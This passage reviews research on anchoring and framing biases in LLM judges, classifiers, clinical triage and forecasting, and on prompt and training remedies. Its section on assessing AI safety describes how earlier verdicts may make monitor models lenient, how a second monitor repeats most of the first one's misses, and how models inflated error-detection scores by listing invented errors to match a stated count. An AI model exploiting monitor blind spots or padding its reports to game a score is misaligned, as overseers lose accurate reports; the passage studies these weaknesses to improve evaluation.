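| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | 0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | 0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.02 | +4.2 |

Scores fell reliably for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, although the effects for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B were only just statistically significant. The increases in the pass rate for the last two judges could be due to chance. Within the Llama family, the effect did not consistently rise or fall with model size: it was largest in the smallest model and smallest in the middle-sized one.

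The kind of task mattered more. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews, perhaps because code gives a judge more to check. However, each category has only five texts, and all eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Reacting to a number or to a rejection

Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so every judge in the third condition in effect read that someone had rejected the text. It might be reasonable for a judge to lower its own score a little in response, but it should lower it more for an earlier score of 1.0 than for a 3.9, which is just below the pass mark.

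Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing text. The average score was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The first digit of the new score was almost always 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 seemed to react to the rejection itself, not to how low the earlier score was, although the first digit doesn't show changes after the decimal point.

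On a summarisation text, GPT-4.1's new score did rise with the earlier one, by 0.27 points for each extra point (an anchoring index of 0.27). A warning to disregard earlier scores and revision notes reduced the index to about zero, but the gap between scores with and without the added information was 0.46 points, slightly larger than the 0.43 when the prompt had no warning. An experimenter who compared only low and high earlier scores would have concluded that the warning worked. Asking for step-by-step analysis widened the gap to 0.63 points.

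The warning also raised GPT-4.1's score for the same text from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no earlier score to disregard. With an earlier score present, the warning raised the average from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark. A developer who looked only at the second result might think the bias had gone, but the warning had raised scores in both conditions.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number beside it, because the second condition left out both. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would need the same block of text with an irrelevant number in it. They also did not test earlier scores above the pass mark, so their scoring experiment doesn't show whether a good score makes a judge lenient.

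### Wrong labels on real messages

The same researchers ran a second test on 441 messages from a company's marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama-3-8B, had got 222 of them wrong and 219 right, and GPT-4.1 then classified all 441 again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 mistakes when it didn't see the old label, and 11.3% when the prompt contained it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the prompt's wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly.

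The warning helped more here than in the scoring test, weakening the wrong label's influence without reliably removing it. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown, though the margin of error allows a loss of about five points, and 7 of 163 correct answers changed to the wrong label. On the 222 original mistakes, the wrong label still reduced the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning.

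All the labels in this test were wrong, which is the right way to measure how much labels sway a model but doesn't show how a real system would perform. In use, the old classifier's labels would be right about half the time. If GPT-4.1 saw them, it would correct about 23 fewer of the 222 mistakes. Its overall accuracy would stay the same if the correct labels helped it get 23 more of the other 219 messages right, raising its accuracy there from 76% to about 87%. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test correct labels, so the overall effect could be positive or negative. The lost corrections are a clearer concern for a company that uses the second model specifically to catch the first one's mistakes.

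### Telling a model how many errors to expect

The earlier information can also be a count, such as a note that a document has three problems. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. One version of the prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two.

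The error counts stated in the two prompts differed by four. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported counts that differed by 3.3 to 3.7 between the prompts, which gives an anchoring index between 0.82 and 0.94. The index for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 0.05 or less. However, both Gemini models missed two or three errors per passage whatever count the prompt stated, so their low index may reflect a general tendency to report few errors.

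Copying the number can make a model look better at finding errors. One common score compares only the counts:

score = 2 × the smaller count ÷ (reported count + true count).

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one ("theirselves") when the prompt gave no number, and scored 0.4. When told to find six, it listed that error again and added five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks, and its score doubled to 0.8. It would have scored a perfect 1 if it had been told the true number and listed four imaginary errors.

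Yang found the same pattern across 83 passages that the models also corrected. Stating the true number raised the count score by 0.22 on average, but raised the score for the corrections by only 0.04. Both scores run from 0 to 1 but aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference between the two gains was reliable for five of the six models.

The prompt in this experiment specified how many errors to find, so the models may have been following an instruction rather than misjudging the text. Yang does not say which. Either way, a reviewer told to expect too few problems may stop early, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on a passage with four errors, where its list shrank from eleven items to two. In several models, a low count even improved a score based on the errors they described, because that score gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to finding every error. A safety reviewer usually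 cares more about finding every error.

### Why a small shift matters near a cut-off

Suppose the payments company's judge rates security alerts from 0 to 10, and an analyst sees only those rated 7 or more. On the evidence alone, the judge would rate one alert 7.2. An earlier filter scored it 3, and with that score in the prompt, the judge rates it 6.8. The rating moves only 0.4 points, about a tenth of the 4.2-point gap between 7.2 and 3, but it falls below 7, so the analyst never sees the alert.

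The effect on a whole queue depends on how many alerts are near the line. Suppose the company gets 10,000 alerts a month and, without earlier scores, their ratings would follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The next table shows what happens if low earlier scores reduce every rating by the same amount. The smallest and largest reductions match the smallest and largest reliable effects in the study of eight judges.

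| Reduction in every rating | Alerts an analyst sees | Alerts lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | – |
| 0.09 | 183 | 45 (20%) |
| 0.40 | 82 | 146 (64%) |
| 0.71 | 34 | 194 (85%) |

A reduction of only 0.4 on a ten-point scale removes almost two-thirds of the alerts, because 146 of the 228 had ratings between 7.0 and 7.4. In a queue where serious cases are rare, most cases above the alert threshold are only just above it.

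These losses are probably larger than they would be in a real queue. The standardised effects come from texts chosen to be of similar quality, and the same shift in points would be a smaller fraction of the spread among real alerts. The lost alerts are also the ones the judge considered least serious, since an alert rated 9 would not be lost. This is reassuring only if the ratings are accurate, because a real attack underrated at 7.2 would also be lost.

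An average shift of zero can hide the problem. If half the alerts have low earlier scores that reduce their ratings by 0.4, and the other half have high ones that raise them by 0.4, the average rating stays the same. But 73 of the original 228 alerts drop below the line and about 160 others rise above it, so the analyst has more alerts to read and still misses about a third of the ones that should have been included.

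The study of eight judges shows the same gap between scores and decisions. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1 lowered their scores by similar amounts, but the share of texts that passed fell twice as much for Qwen. The company should therefore count how many alerts cross the threshold in each direction when it adds the earlier score. It would also have to check some closed alerts by hand to find any that were wrongly closed. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes such a check for a model judge that reviews clinical decisions. Senior physicians who had not seen the judge's verdict reviewed the disputed decisions and a random 10% of the rest.

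### Patients and software vulnerabilities

Evidence from medical triage is less direct, because the experiments vary the description of the case rather than a label attached to it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, assign patients to one of five urgency levels. The models read a conversation between a nurse and a patient in stages, starting with the patient's main complaint. Extra information barely improved their answers and sometimes made them worse.

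When the models could choose at which stage to decide, most decided early. On 50 conversations, the best model scored 0.30 for agreement with the correct levels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three expert clinicians, who tended to wait longer, scored at least 0.89 on the same conversations.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the complaint, but one of their tests suggests that the models rely on the complaint wherever it appears and make little use of the rest of the conversation. The models performed the same when the complaint came at the end as when it came first, whereas a first impression should have less influence once it no longer comes first. This points to a failure to weigh evidence rather than an effect of order. Shuffling the whole conversation did change the results, but a shuffled conversation is also harder to follow.

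There is older evidence that the order of information can matter. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the description began with coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with the patient's history of lung disease. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the newer models in the triage study may not behave this way.

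Knowing the outcome of a case can also sway a model that reviews a past decision. In the same experiments, GPT-4 rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. The bias can be much smaller in newer models on other tasks. Jhang told Gemini 3.8 Flash what happened next in 90 everyday situations and found an average hindsight bias of 2 percentage points at a low reasoning setting and 4 at a high one.

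Removing every clue to the outcome from a case file is hard. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined which words in case summaries pointed to the diagnosis. Most were descriptions of symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations, which a filter for the names of diseases would leave in. A security alert may have the same problem if an analyst wrote its summary after deciding that the alert was harmless.

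An earlier opinion tends to push up a model's rating of a software vulnerability. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models, the newest from early 2025, to rate 240 vulnerability reports on a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The people who find the flaws write the reports, and they usually earn larger rewards for more severe flaws. Under every prompt, the models overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

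Feng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to models treating a flaw's possible consequences as if they had happened. In a small trial, they rewrote one report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effects, and a leading model lowered its rating from 6.1 to 4.2. The rewriting changed more than the reporter's opinion, so this isn't a clean test of anchoring, but it does show that real ratings can move much further than the 0.4 points in the alert example. The rating is calculated from eight component ratings, and in one of their cases changing a single component moved the total by up to 1.4 points. A flaw counts as "high" from 7.0, so one component can decide whether anyone treats it as urgent.

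### Assessing the safety of AI systems

Developers use model judges to rate how dangerous or dishonest another AI system's output is. This task closely resembles the scoring experiment, since the judge applies written rules to a text and may see a score from an earlier round. Such a score will probably sway some judges, and people probably can't tell which ones from their size or maker. The compliance messages are an even closer match, because the judge had to decide whether content broke a rule.

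The size of the effect is much less certain. None of these experiments used long records of an AI agent's actions, and none tested the leading models of late 2026. The small effect on code reviews might mean that earlier scores sway judges less when they check technical work, but that result comes from only five texts. For a safety assessor, an earlier verdict of "safe" is the most dangerous kind and also the least studied, since all the earlier scores in the main experiment were bad ones. Some of the wrong labels in the message test described a rule-breaking message as compliant, but the published results do not separate these from the other wrong labels.

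The message test also gives a rough idea of how much a second monitor adds. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of dangerous transcripts. If the second also misses 10%, independently, only 1% get past both. But in the message test, GPT-4.1 repeated 66% of the first classifier's mistakes without seeing its labels, and 82% when it saw them. At those rates, 6.6% of dangerous transcripts would get past both monitors with the labels hidden, and 8.2% with them visible. Hiding the labels would help, but most of the increase over 1% comes from cases that are difficult for both models. These percentages come from one pair of models and a weak first classifier, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict how often real monitors fail.

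The error-count study applies most clearly to how developers test monitors. If a test prompt reveals how many rule violations a transcript contains, a monitor can score well by reporting that number. Developers should check whether the monitor found the right violations, especially if they will use the score to choose a monitor.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that when developers use a judge's scores to choose or train the system it assesses, selection can favour errors the judge overlooks. If an earlier "safe" verdict makes a judge lenient, versions with faults missed in the first round would keep passing in later rounds. No experiment here has shown this. A developer could check for it by giving the judge the same transcripts with no earlier verdict, with a "safe" one and with an "unsafe" one. *ChatGPT Health performance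 in a structured test of triage recommendations* used this kind of design for medical advice, with each of its 60 patient descriptions serving as its own control.

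## Can a different way of asking reduce the biases?

The payments company could delete an earlier score from the prompt before its judge reads an alert, or leave the score in and tell the judge to ignore it. The instruction is easier to add, but deleting the score is much more reliable. Other remedies include asking for five estimates instead of one and asking the same question in opposite words.

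### Telling the model to ignore a number

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested four instructions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using twelve questions from a game in which people predict things like the weather. A typical prompt gave a useful fact, such as last Sunday's temperature in Ottawa (68°F), and a supposed expert's prediction, either low (60°F) or high (76°F). The four instructions were to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, and to reflect on the answer and correct it.

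The table shows how far apart the average answers were after the two predictions, as a share of the gap between the predictions. Each figure is an average over the twelve questions.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

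None of the instructions clearly helped. Following an expert's prediction can be sensible, but not when the prompt says to ignore it. Even with that instruction, the answers still differed by almost nine-tenths of the gap.

The instruction may have made the task harder by repeating that the number was an expert's answer. A warning worked somewhat better in the test with wrong labels on marketing messages, where it weakened the labels' influence on GPT-4.1 but did not reliably remove it.

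### Does more reasoning help?

Later models reason at length without being told to. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, o1 and QwQ, as buyers in simulated negotiations over 161 items from online classified advertisements. In some negotiations the seller opened with a price above its target, and in some of those the prompt warned the buyer about this tactic.

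The researchers scored each deal from the buyer's side, with 1 for the buyer's target price and 0 for the highest price they assumed the buyer would accept. For an apartment that the buyer wanted for $1,530 a month and the seller for $2,550, a score 0.1 lower means the buyer pays about $71 more a month. The next table shows how much the high opening price cost each buyer on average.

| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
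|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning, built on Qwen2.5) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, but o1 did no better than GPT-4o until the prompt included a warning. The warning gave the model, which played the buyer, a reason to discount the opening price, and it helped o1 much more than GPT-4o. QwQ resisted the high opening price even without a warning, but its extra training may have changed more than its reasoning.

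*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found no evidence that reasoning reduces bias in newer models. The study used 30 of Malberg's management scenarios, five for each of six biases, and compared versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without reasoning. Anchors moved the answers by an average of 16% of the response scale. Across all six biases, the reasoning versions were more biased in every model family, by an average of 3% of the scale, but chance could explain the difference.

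Most of these models did not reason for long. Claude used about 440 to 620 tokens on average, regardless of how many the researchers allowed, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that reason for many pages. The anchoring scenarios also give no source for the number, so more reasoning could not have revealed that it was irrelevant.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by only about a tenth, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Kraishan contrasts this with reasoning, which showed no benefit. The contrast is weak, because the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models was too imprecise to detect such a small improvement.

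Huang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced anchoring more than the other remedies they tested, but no remedy eliminated it. Reasoning is most dependable when the model can calculate the answer, which it cannot do when forecasting a ceasefire. In Jhang's problems on updating a probability after new evidence, four models were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points when they answered directly and 0.8 when they wrote out the arithmetic.

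### Showing two anchors

Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 the low and high predictions together. On eight of the twelve questions, the predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and its answer after seeing both was close to that original answer. On one question, GPT-4 answered 68.0 with neither prediction and 68.5 with both. When it saw only one prediction and was told to reason step by step, it answered 60.9 or 75.7, depending on which prediction it saw.

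On the other four questions, both predictions were on the same side, and showing both didn't correct the error. On one of them, GPT-4 answered 6 when shown neither prediction and 10 when shown both.

Balancing a high anchor with a low one is of limited use against irrelevant numbers. To place the anchors on either side of the unanchored answer, the company has to know that answer, and it could then simply use it. Balancing is also difficult for rare events. If the unanchored estimate is 5% and the staff newsletter contains 80%, the high anchor is 75 points above the estimate, and no percentage is 75 points below it. Measured in log odds, the equally distant low anchor would be about 0.07%, but nobody has shown that the two would cancel out.

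Showing a model several figures makes more sense when each one is evidence. Two independent experts' forecasts are more informative than one, even if both are above the model's first guess. The model should move towards them rather than return to that guess.

### Asking a copy that has not seen the information

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared telling a model to disregard information with withholding it. Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision appeared with every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender to show what each model would decide without that information.

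The researchers measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no", calculated from token probabilities. The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers were from the ones it gave when it really lacked the information.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
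| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Edited version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from its blind answers, the ones it gave when the case omitted race and gender. In the last condition, the conversation also contained a version of the case without race or gender, and the prompt told the model to consider only that version. The answers still differed from the blind ones because the original case was still in the conversation.

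A distance of 3.85 is large if it raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 98%, but it makes no practical difference if the increase is from 99.9% to 99.998%. The instructions helped by partly reducing the average differences between groups, but they also shifted answers for everyone, often towards "yes". An experimenter who compared only the group averages would have missed that shift.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which could see only that question. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. The models often edited the questions imperfectly. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its questions, but a third of those it wrote under that instruction still contained pronouns such as "he" or "she".

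To test the method without these mistakes, the researchers wrote the edited question themselves and showed each model a blind copy's answer. Both models usually followed that answer, and their own answers came closer to the blind ones than with any of the instructions alone.

The models did not always follow the blind copy. In a second experiment, on 60 personal disputes, the copy was not told which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing favouritism, although the model may have been weighing two conflicting pieces of information. Either way, a company that wants a blind answer should use the copy's answer directly instead of passing it back to a model that has the withheld information.

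The experiments did not include numerical anchors, but a number cannot influence a model that never receives it. It is uncertain whether editing can remove the anchors without also removing useful evidence. For example, a filter that deletes every percentage from the payments company's prompt would remove the newsletter's 80%, but also a rival's 12% outage rate.

One solution is for a model to select the passages relevant to the question, without estimating anything, and for software to pass only those passages to a new conversation. The company could test this filter by planting irrelevant and useful figures, then counting how many of each get through. Forecasting before seeing a market price uses the same principle but loses no information, because the model takes the price into account afterwards.

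### Five estimates instead of one

Jhang tested a format that asks for five estimates, each weighted by how likely the model thinks it is. The weights add up to 1, and the final answer is the weighted average. For the birdwatching truck driver, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The average was 1.925%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%.

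The effect on anchoring depended on the model. With random numbers as anchors, the index for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.95 to 0.34, so its estimates after the high anchor went from 115% to 32% above those after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.20 and the difference from 3% to 17%. Jhang reports these changes without a formal test. They may occur because a model that would have copied the anchor has to produce other values, while a model that would have given the right answer has to add values it would not otherwise give, and the anchor is an easy one to add.

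Five estimates in one answer aren't independent, because they share a prompt and the model generates each one from text that includes the earlier ones. If the newsletter's 80% has raised the first estimate from 5% to 12%, the others may be 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and the average of all five is still 13%. Asking in five separate conversations prevents the estimates from influencing each other, but if all five prompts contain the newsletter, averaging won't remove its effect.

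The five-estimate format can also raise the average for rare events, because estimates near zero have little room to go lower and plenty to go higher. For example, equal weights on 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 5% give an average of about 1.6%, three times the middle estimate. A similar effect may explain a result near 100%. When Jhang told gpt-oss-120b what had happened and then asked how likely it was, its answers were 10.7 points further below 100% with the five-estimate format. But the same format moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer to 100%.

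A later experiment, on the four models from the success-and-failure problems, separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them.

| Format | Average error in updating (points) | Gap between success and failure wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic written out | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Five estimates, no weights | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.5 | 4.0 |

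Asking the models for weights increased the error in updating by about 2.8 points. The request did the harm by changing the estimates themselves, since it made little difference whether Jhang then used the weights or took a simple average. Asking for five unweighted estimates almost eliminated the framing gap but made updating less accurate, so reducing one bias does not guarantee better probabilities.

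Changing the response scale had a similar drawback. Jhang asked for some answers on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The share of answers that repeated a percentage from the prompt fell from 31% to 1%, partly because most percentages no longer fitted on the scale. However, the average error rose by 6.8 points.

### Asking in opposite words

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) presents a procedure for reducing framing effects in tests of social bias. The model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite wording, uses both versions to write a guideline for answering consistently, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls instead of one.

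In the main test, models choose which of two people from different social groups fits a description. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "Unknown". Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the difference in bias between negative and positive wordings by 92% on average. The improvement was smaller when models wrote free-form answers to questions based on stereotypes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in the rate of harmful answers fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

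Lim and colleagues did not test forecasts, and their main result may not transfer to forecasting. A procedure that makes a model more cautious will do well on questions where "Unknown" is always the correct answer. A forecaster that reacted to the same procedure by moving every estimate towards 50% would become more consistent but less accurate. Showing the model both wordings is the part most likely to transfer, since stating both probabilities also made advice much more consistent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

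For a probability, a simpler method is to ask both questions in separate conversations and average them:

estimate = [P(outage) + 1 − P(no outage)] ÷ 2.

The model that gave 5% for an outage and 88% for no outage in effect gave two estimates of an outage, 5% and 12%, which average 8.5%. Averaging removes the contradiction but not necessarily the error. If the true chance is 8%, the average is better than either answer. If it is 5%, the company would have done better to use the first answer, but it had no way of knowing that. An anchor that raises the estimate under both wordings will also raise the average.

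For rare events, the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds matters here, as it does when combining a forecast with a market price.

Jhang has the closest direct evidence for this kind of correction, from problems with three possible outcomes. The average error was 8.7 points when the prompt required the probabilities to add up to 100%, and 7.4 when the models answered without that requirement and Jhang rescaled the probabilities afterwards. Asking about each outcome separately and rescaling the answers gave an error of 7.0, which was not reliably better than 7.4. These gains are modest, and they come from problems with known answers.

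### Which remedies to try first

The table ranks the remedies for a forecaster by the strength of the evidence and the cost.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence | Useful information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant numbers before the model reads the prompt | A filter or one extra call | Certain to work if the filter is accurate | Any evidence the filter deletes by mistake |
| Write out the arithmetic | A longer answer | Strong when the prompt determines the answer | None |
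| Average opposite wordings | One extra call | Removes contradictions; small gains in related tests | None |
| Use more reasoning | A longer answer | Mixed | None by design |
| Tell the model to ignore a number | Almost none | Poor in older models, partial in others | The number's value, if it was evidence |
| Ask for five weighted estimates | A longer answer | Helps some models and harms others | Some response to good advice |
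| Show a high and a low anchor | A second figure | Twelve questions on one old model | Evidence that points in one direction |
| Use DeFrame | Three extra calls | Strong in fairness tests, none in forecasting | Possibly justified confidence |

The entry on good advice comes from Jhang's everyday decisions. Under the five-estimate format, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash responded less to an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances.

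A remedy that works on factual questions may not work on forecasts. Owusu and colleagues describe anchoring as a failure of robustness, not just a lack of knowledge. The company should therefore run the test with random and reliable labels on unresolved questions, with and without the remedy. If the remedy reduces the effect of both labels equally, it is also discarding evidence, and the company should improve the filter instead.

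## Can the biases be trained out?

Removing a stray number from a prompt fixes only that prompt, so a lasting fix would have to change how the model works. Developers can reward models for accurate forecasts, train them to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, or adjust their internal activations each time they run. Ordinary post-training is not enough, since the instruction-tuned models that Owusu and Feldman tested still anchored.

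### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Forecast training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores. It usually has four steps:

1. The developer picks a question that has resolved and shows the model only material from before the outcome.
2. The model answers the question several times, each time with a probability.
3. Software scores every answer against the outcome, often with the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better.
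4. The software adjusts the weights to make the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

The Brier score suits this purpose because stating the true probability gives the best average result. If an event has a true chance of q and the model answers f, its average Brier score is

q × (1 − f)² + (1 − q) × f² = q × (1 − q) + (f − q)².

The model can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when f equals q. For an outage with a true chance of 20%, answering 20% gives an average of 0.16. Answering 10% or 30% gives 0.17, and answering 50% gives 0.25.

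Other plausible scores lack this property. If the developer penalised the model by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty would be 0.32 for answering 20% but only 0.20 for answering 0%, so the model would learn to rule out outages. Rewarding correct yes-or-no answers doesn't work either, because it does not penalise overconfidence, as Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

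Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from 2025, on 1,028 events from a prediction market. The model searched dated news articles and made forecasts at several points before each event resolved. On 230 later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

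Most of the trained model's gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original, while the better articles it found improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02. Anchoring affects this same step, but Ye and colleagues' main results include no test with irrelevant numbers or reworded questions.

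*OpenForecaster*, a post about a model trained on questions based on news, comes closest to a before-and-after test of framing. It reports consistency checks on long-term forecasts, measured by how much a bettor could profit from the contradictions. Training reduced contradictions between paraphrases by 33% but increased those between a question and its negation by 46%. The second result matters more for a company that might ask about either outages or uptime.

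Forecast training alone may also fail to reduce anchoring, because most numbers in articles about a question are informative and the reward encourages the model to use them. The model would learn to ignore the staff newsletter's 80% only if the training prompts contained such numbers, and even then the signal would be weak. Moving from a correct 5% to 12% adds only 0.0049 to the average Brier score, while the score of a correct 5% forecast on a single question is either 0.0025 or 0.9025, depending on whether the event happens.

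### Why rare disasters are hard to learn from

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,028 questions, the number Ye and colleagues used, each about a possible disaster with a true chance of 0.1%. There is a 36% chance that none of the disasters happens. In that case, 0% would be the best-scoring answer to every question, and the model would learn that these disasters are impossible. A logarithmic score gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty if the event happens, but that can't help if none of the events in the training data happened.

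A common step in the training software can make the problem worse. Before adjusting the weights, the software divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the true chance is 20% and the model's answers cluster closely around it. Raising a forecast by one point improves the Brier score by about 0.016 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.004 if it doesn't. These effects balance on average because 0.2 × 0.016 equals 0.8 × 0.004. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them the same size, so training pushes the forecasts down four times as often as it pushes them up, and they sink towards 0%.

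When Ye and colleagues left out the division, the model's probabilities improved, with no significant change in how often its top choice was right. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) had warned that long training on outcomes can push forecasts to 0% or 100%, and suggested stopping training early.

Developers could also train on market prices, which are available before the outcome. Xu and colleagues describe this as accepting more bias in return for less variance, because a price is less noisy than a single outcome but the model also learns the traders' mistakes. A model trained on live events, as in *FutureWorld* (2026), can't have already seen the outcomes. In that paper's experiment, forecasts improved over eight days of training, but so short a period contains few disasters.

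Simulations can supply as many rare events as a developer wants. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a city-building game to a chosen year, saved it and replayed it from that point 1,000 times with different random events. If a disaster happens in 12 of the replays, its probability is about 1.2%, so the researchers can compare a forecast with that probability instead of with a single outcome.

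All 24 models overestimated when tested on 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the average true chance was 1.5%. Some overestimation is expected, because choosing questions by their true probability leaves out similar-looking events that were more likely. Even so, eight models did no better than a simple base rate from the other cities.

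Lee and colleagues suggest training models on simulations but have not yet tried it. A model trained this way might learn only how often disasters happen in the simulations.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can be used even when events are too rare to provide many outcomes. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) first collected GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They then added a cue to each question, such as a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was correct, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway.

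The table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The middle column is a control, in which the model was trained on its own answers to questions without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
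| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training therefore also reduced biases it did not include, though unevenly. Of these, the irrelevant fact most resembles an incidental anchor, since it mentions a letter's position in the alphabet. The bias from option order barely decreased, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. Framing effects may be hard to remove for the same reason, since "outage" and "uptime" are part of the question.

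*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with one that trains the model's internal activations to match those from the prompt without the cue. The two methods reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions about equally well on Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models. The researchers warn that a model trained this way might ignore too much.

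In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models from 2024. All four reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. Matching activations reduced Llama's tendency to follow wrong cues by 82% when the cues came before the answer options, as in training, but by only 17% when they came after.

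Ignoring both correct and wrong cues is not clearly a fault in this experiment. The cues came with no reason to believe them, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a correct cue from a wrong one. Only about 20% of the cues in training were correct, so ignoring them was sensible.

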